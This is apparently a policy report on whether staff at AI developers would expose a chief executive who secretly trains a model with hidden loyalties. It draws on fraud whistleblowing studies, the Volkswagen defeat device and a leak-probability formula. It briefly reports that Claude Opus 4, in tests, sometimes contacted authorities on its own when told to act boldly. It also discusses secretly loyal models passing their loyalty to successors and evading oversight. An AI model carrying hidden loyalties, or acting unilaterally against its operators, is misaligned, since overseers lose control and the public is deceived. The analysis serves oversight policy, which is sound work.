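There is not yet good data on what stops staff at AI developers from speaking up or how their companies handle concerns. The whistleblower nonprofit AIWI has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University that asks about both, for staff at six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not appear to have released results. The survey may underrepresent staff who distrust every reporting channel, since they may distrust a survey too.

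Some insiders have told whistleblower advocates that they don't know how their company's channel works and feel uncomfortable asking. One thought that using it would more likely bring subtle consequences than dismissal. A few interviews can't show how common such views are, but they suggest that a channel may exist for years without staff considering it usable.

Companies' policies are slightly better documented. When the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) surveyed developers, OpenAI had a public policy, while xAI and Anthropic had private ones. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, preferred not to answer. Anthropic later decided to publish its policy without direct pressure from regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* One company, which The Information did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign to get companies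 to publish their policies.

OpenAI has had an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. According to OpenAI (2026), the compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and certain issues may go to the board's audit committee. Employees might hesitate to use the line because one of these teams would presumably also investigate leaks. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. That would help, but a low number could mean that staff have few concerns or that they are afraid to raise them.

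### How concealed fraud comes to light

Research on corporate fraud is much further along. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees brought 17% of the cases to light, industry regulators and the media 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress or had their duties significantly altered.

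Financial rewards seemed to matter a great deal. In healthcare, where a whistleblower can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such lawsuits were rarely possible. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. None of the AI whistleblower laws described earlier pays a reward.

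*Occupational Fraud 2024*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, gives higher numbers. It covers 1,921 cases that the association's members investigated in 138 countries. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and just over half of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered roughly 22% of all the cases. External audits uncovered 3%. In most of these cases, someone was stealing from their own employer, which wanted to catch the thief. At the example company, the culprit is the man in charge, so the lower figure from Dyck and colleagues is probably the better guide.

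For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries and the years from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were employees, and at least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of cases (the range reflects missing information). Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, though Beri and Baker suspect the figure is low because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous.

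Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. This is somewhat encouraging for the example company, where everyone with direct knowledge is complicit. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half first reported to someone inside their organisation, but over 80% had gone outside it by their last report.

### Frauds that nobody found

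All three studies count only wrongdoing that came to light, so they can show who exposed it but not how often wrongdoing is exposed. Beri and Baker acknowledge this limitation in their own sample, which contains only whistleblowers who succeeded. The ongoing wrongdoing in their sample typically lasted about three years, but that figure excludes schemes that are still running.

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2024), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected. When the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, and regulators and journalists examined those companies unusually closely. The researchers assumed that this scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients and compared the result with other companies. They concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. If the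 scrutiny missed some, the true share is lower.

If employees expose 17% of the frauds that people discover, and people discover a third of all frauds, then employees expose about 6% of the total. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies with different samples. Accounting fraud also leaves numbers that must eventually add up, while a slanted comparison of bids has no such check. The share of hidden loyalties that employees would expose could therefore well be lower than 6%, though AI developers employ an unusual number of people who worry about this sort of misuse.

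### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is the best-documented case of commercial software that complied with the rules when it detected a test. The company sold cars with this software in the United States from model year 2009, and the deception lasted until 2015.

Outside testers discovered Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions without setting out to catch the company. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure how cleanly three diesel cars ran on American roads, using equipment carried on board. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found that one of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. Both had passed regulators' laboratory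 tests.

The California Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen to explain. For more than a year the company blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled the cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that its staff had also used software updates to make the cars better at recognising tests, while telling regulators and customers that the updates were improvements.

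California regulators tested the repaired cars on the road in 2015 and found that they still emitted too much. Their engineers checked each of Volkswagen's explanations, and none accounted for the results. The regulators then told Volkswagen they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the excess emissions. A car maker cannot sell a new model in the United States without that approval.

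On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told California regulators, against his superiors' instructions, that the company's cars treated their emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception on 3 September, and the EPA announced it on 18 September. In the meantime, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi had deleted thousands of documents, according to the company's guilty plea.

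Independent researchers later took apart the engine software to find out how it recognised the test (Contag and colleagues, 2017, *How They Did It*). The software compared the distance the car had travelled since the engine started with the standard test, which always follows the same pattern of speeds. If the driving departed from that pattern, the car switched to a dirtier mode. The researchers then built a tool to look for the same trick and ran it on about 900 versions of the software. It flagged a possible defeat device in more than 400 of them, covering eight years.

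### Where the comparison with a trained model fails

The same order of events would apply well to an AI developer. Outsiders measured the product in ordinary use and got a result that did not fit the laboratory tests. A regulator that could block sales refused to accept weak explanations, and an insider talked only after that. Neither the measurements nor the insider would necessarily have been enough alone, since Volkswagen held out for over a year after the measurements and no employee had gone to the regulators before them.

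The two kinds of software are less alike.

| | Volkswagen's cars | The example company's model |
|---|---|---|
| When it misbehaved | During most ordinary driving | In rare conversations about particular bids |
| What testers could measure | Nitrogen oxides against a legal limit | A recommendation on which honest experts may differ |
| How it recognised a test | Rules that programmers wrote | Possibly a habit that the model picked up in training, or not at all |
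| What reading the software showed | The rule itself | Billions of numbers with no readable rule |
| Who held a copy | Every owner of a car | The company, which can replace it overnight |
| What a regulator could withhold | Approval to sell | Nothing before release, under current EU or US law |

The first row matters most. Testing two Volkswagens was enough to expose the problem because the cars polluted almost every time they left the laboratory. A week of ordinary use of the example company's chatbot would probably reveal nothing. The company could also withdraw the altered model as soon as anyone asked a pointed question, which Volkswagen could not do with half a million cars it had already sold.

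The parallel is less encouraging for engineers. James Liang, who helped develop the software, cooperated with American prosecutors and still received a 40-month prison sentence. Any of the example company's four engineers who looked up his case might decide to keep quiet.

### The chance that at least one insider reports

Keeping a secret gets harder as more people share it, and a simple formula shows by how much. Suppose *n* people know, apart from the person who gave the order, and each has the same probability *p* of reporting it within a year. If their decisions are independent, meaning that one person's choice says nothing about another's, the chance that at least one reports is

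1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance that each person reports in a year | 1 insider | 4 insiders | 20 insiders | 100 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 8% | 33% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

If each of four engineers has a 5% chance of exposing the chief executive in a given year, he has about a four in five chance of getting through the year without being exposed. Over three years, his risk of exposure rises to 46%. He would have to be fairly reckless to accept that risk, unless he thought he had chosen his engineers well.

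Nobody knows *p* for AI companies. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) conservatively estimates it at about four in a million per person per year, based on three real scandals, including the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed. At that rate, four engineers would almost certainly keep the secret for life. But Grimes counted very large groups, which lowers the estimate because many of their members presumably knew little. The engineers at the example company know everything, but they are also complicit and their employer picked them, which makes them less likely to report than a random colleague who found the file by chance.

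The weakest assumption is that insiders decide independently. The four work together, fear the same man and may own similar amounts of stock. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole group is so loyal or frightened that nobody will ever report, and that otherwise each member has a 10% chance of reporting. Each member's average chance is still 5%. With four insiders, the chance of at least one report falls only from 19% to 17%, but with 100 it falls from 99% to 50%. A large number of insiders therefore protects the public much less than the simple formula implies.

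Volkswagen's experience fits the second version better. If 20 people had known about the software for six years, and each had an independent 2% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would have been about 91%. But nobody went to the regulators until approval for the next year's cars was at stake. One case isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that big secrets will leak on their own.

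### How automated research could shrink the number

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that far fewer people could need to know about a plan to build a secretly loyal model. Today a leader who wants such a model needs skilled staff to build it, and any of them could refuse or report it. Once AI systems can do most AI research, the leader can give the job to them. A secretly loyal model could then help train its successors and pass on its loyalty, so a single alteration might last through many generations of models.

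In the formula, the example company's *n* would drop from four to one, or to zero if the chief executive needed no human help. At zero, there would be nobody with direct knowledge for whistleblower law to protect. The argument was rather speculative when it appeared in 2025, but is less so now that METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have passed an early warning threshold for automating AI research.

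The number may not fall quite so far. A chief executive usually has no personal access to the training system, so somebody would have to grant it and might ask why. He would also need to check that the loyalty worked without damaging the model, which would require more test runs and create more records. If he lacks the skill to judge the results, he has to rely on the AI system's assessment of them.

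The AI system might not cooperate either. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the authorities when it had evidence of serious wrongdoing and had been told to act boldly. This protection is weak because developers keep versions of their models with fewer safeguards, and a chief executive could ask for one.

The stronger objection is that automation makes it easier to find hidden activity as well as to hide it. Anthropic had Claude review millions of its own transcripts for signs of internet access, which no human team could have done. A safety team could have AI systems read every training file and flag every unexplained run. This works only if the chief executive cannot switch off the reviewers or control their training, and at most companies today the chief executive probably could.

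Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to audit their models for secret loyalties and make sure no small group can use the most capable systems without oversight. Requiring two people from different teams to approve every training run would do part of this. It would bring back some of the insiders that automation removes, and the second approver, unlike the four engineers, would not be complicit.
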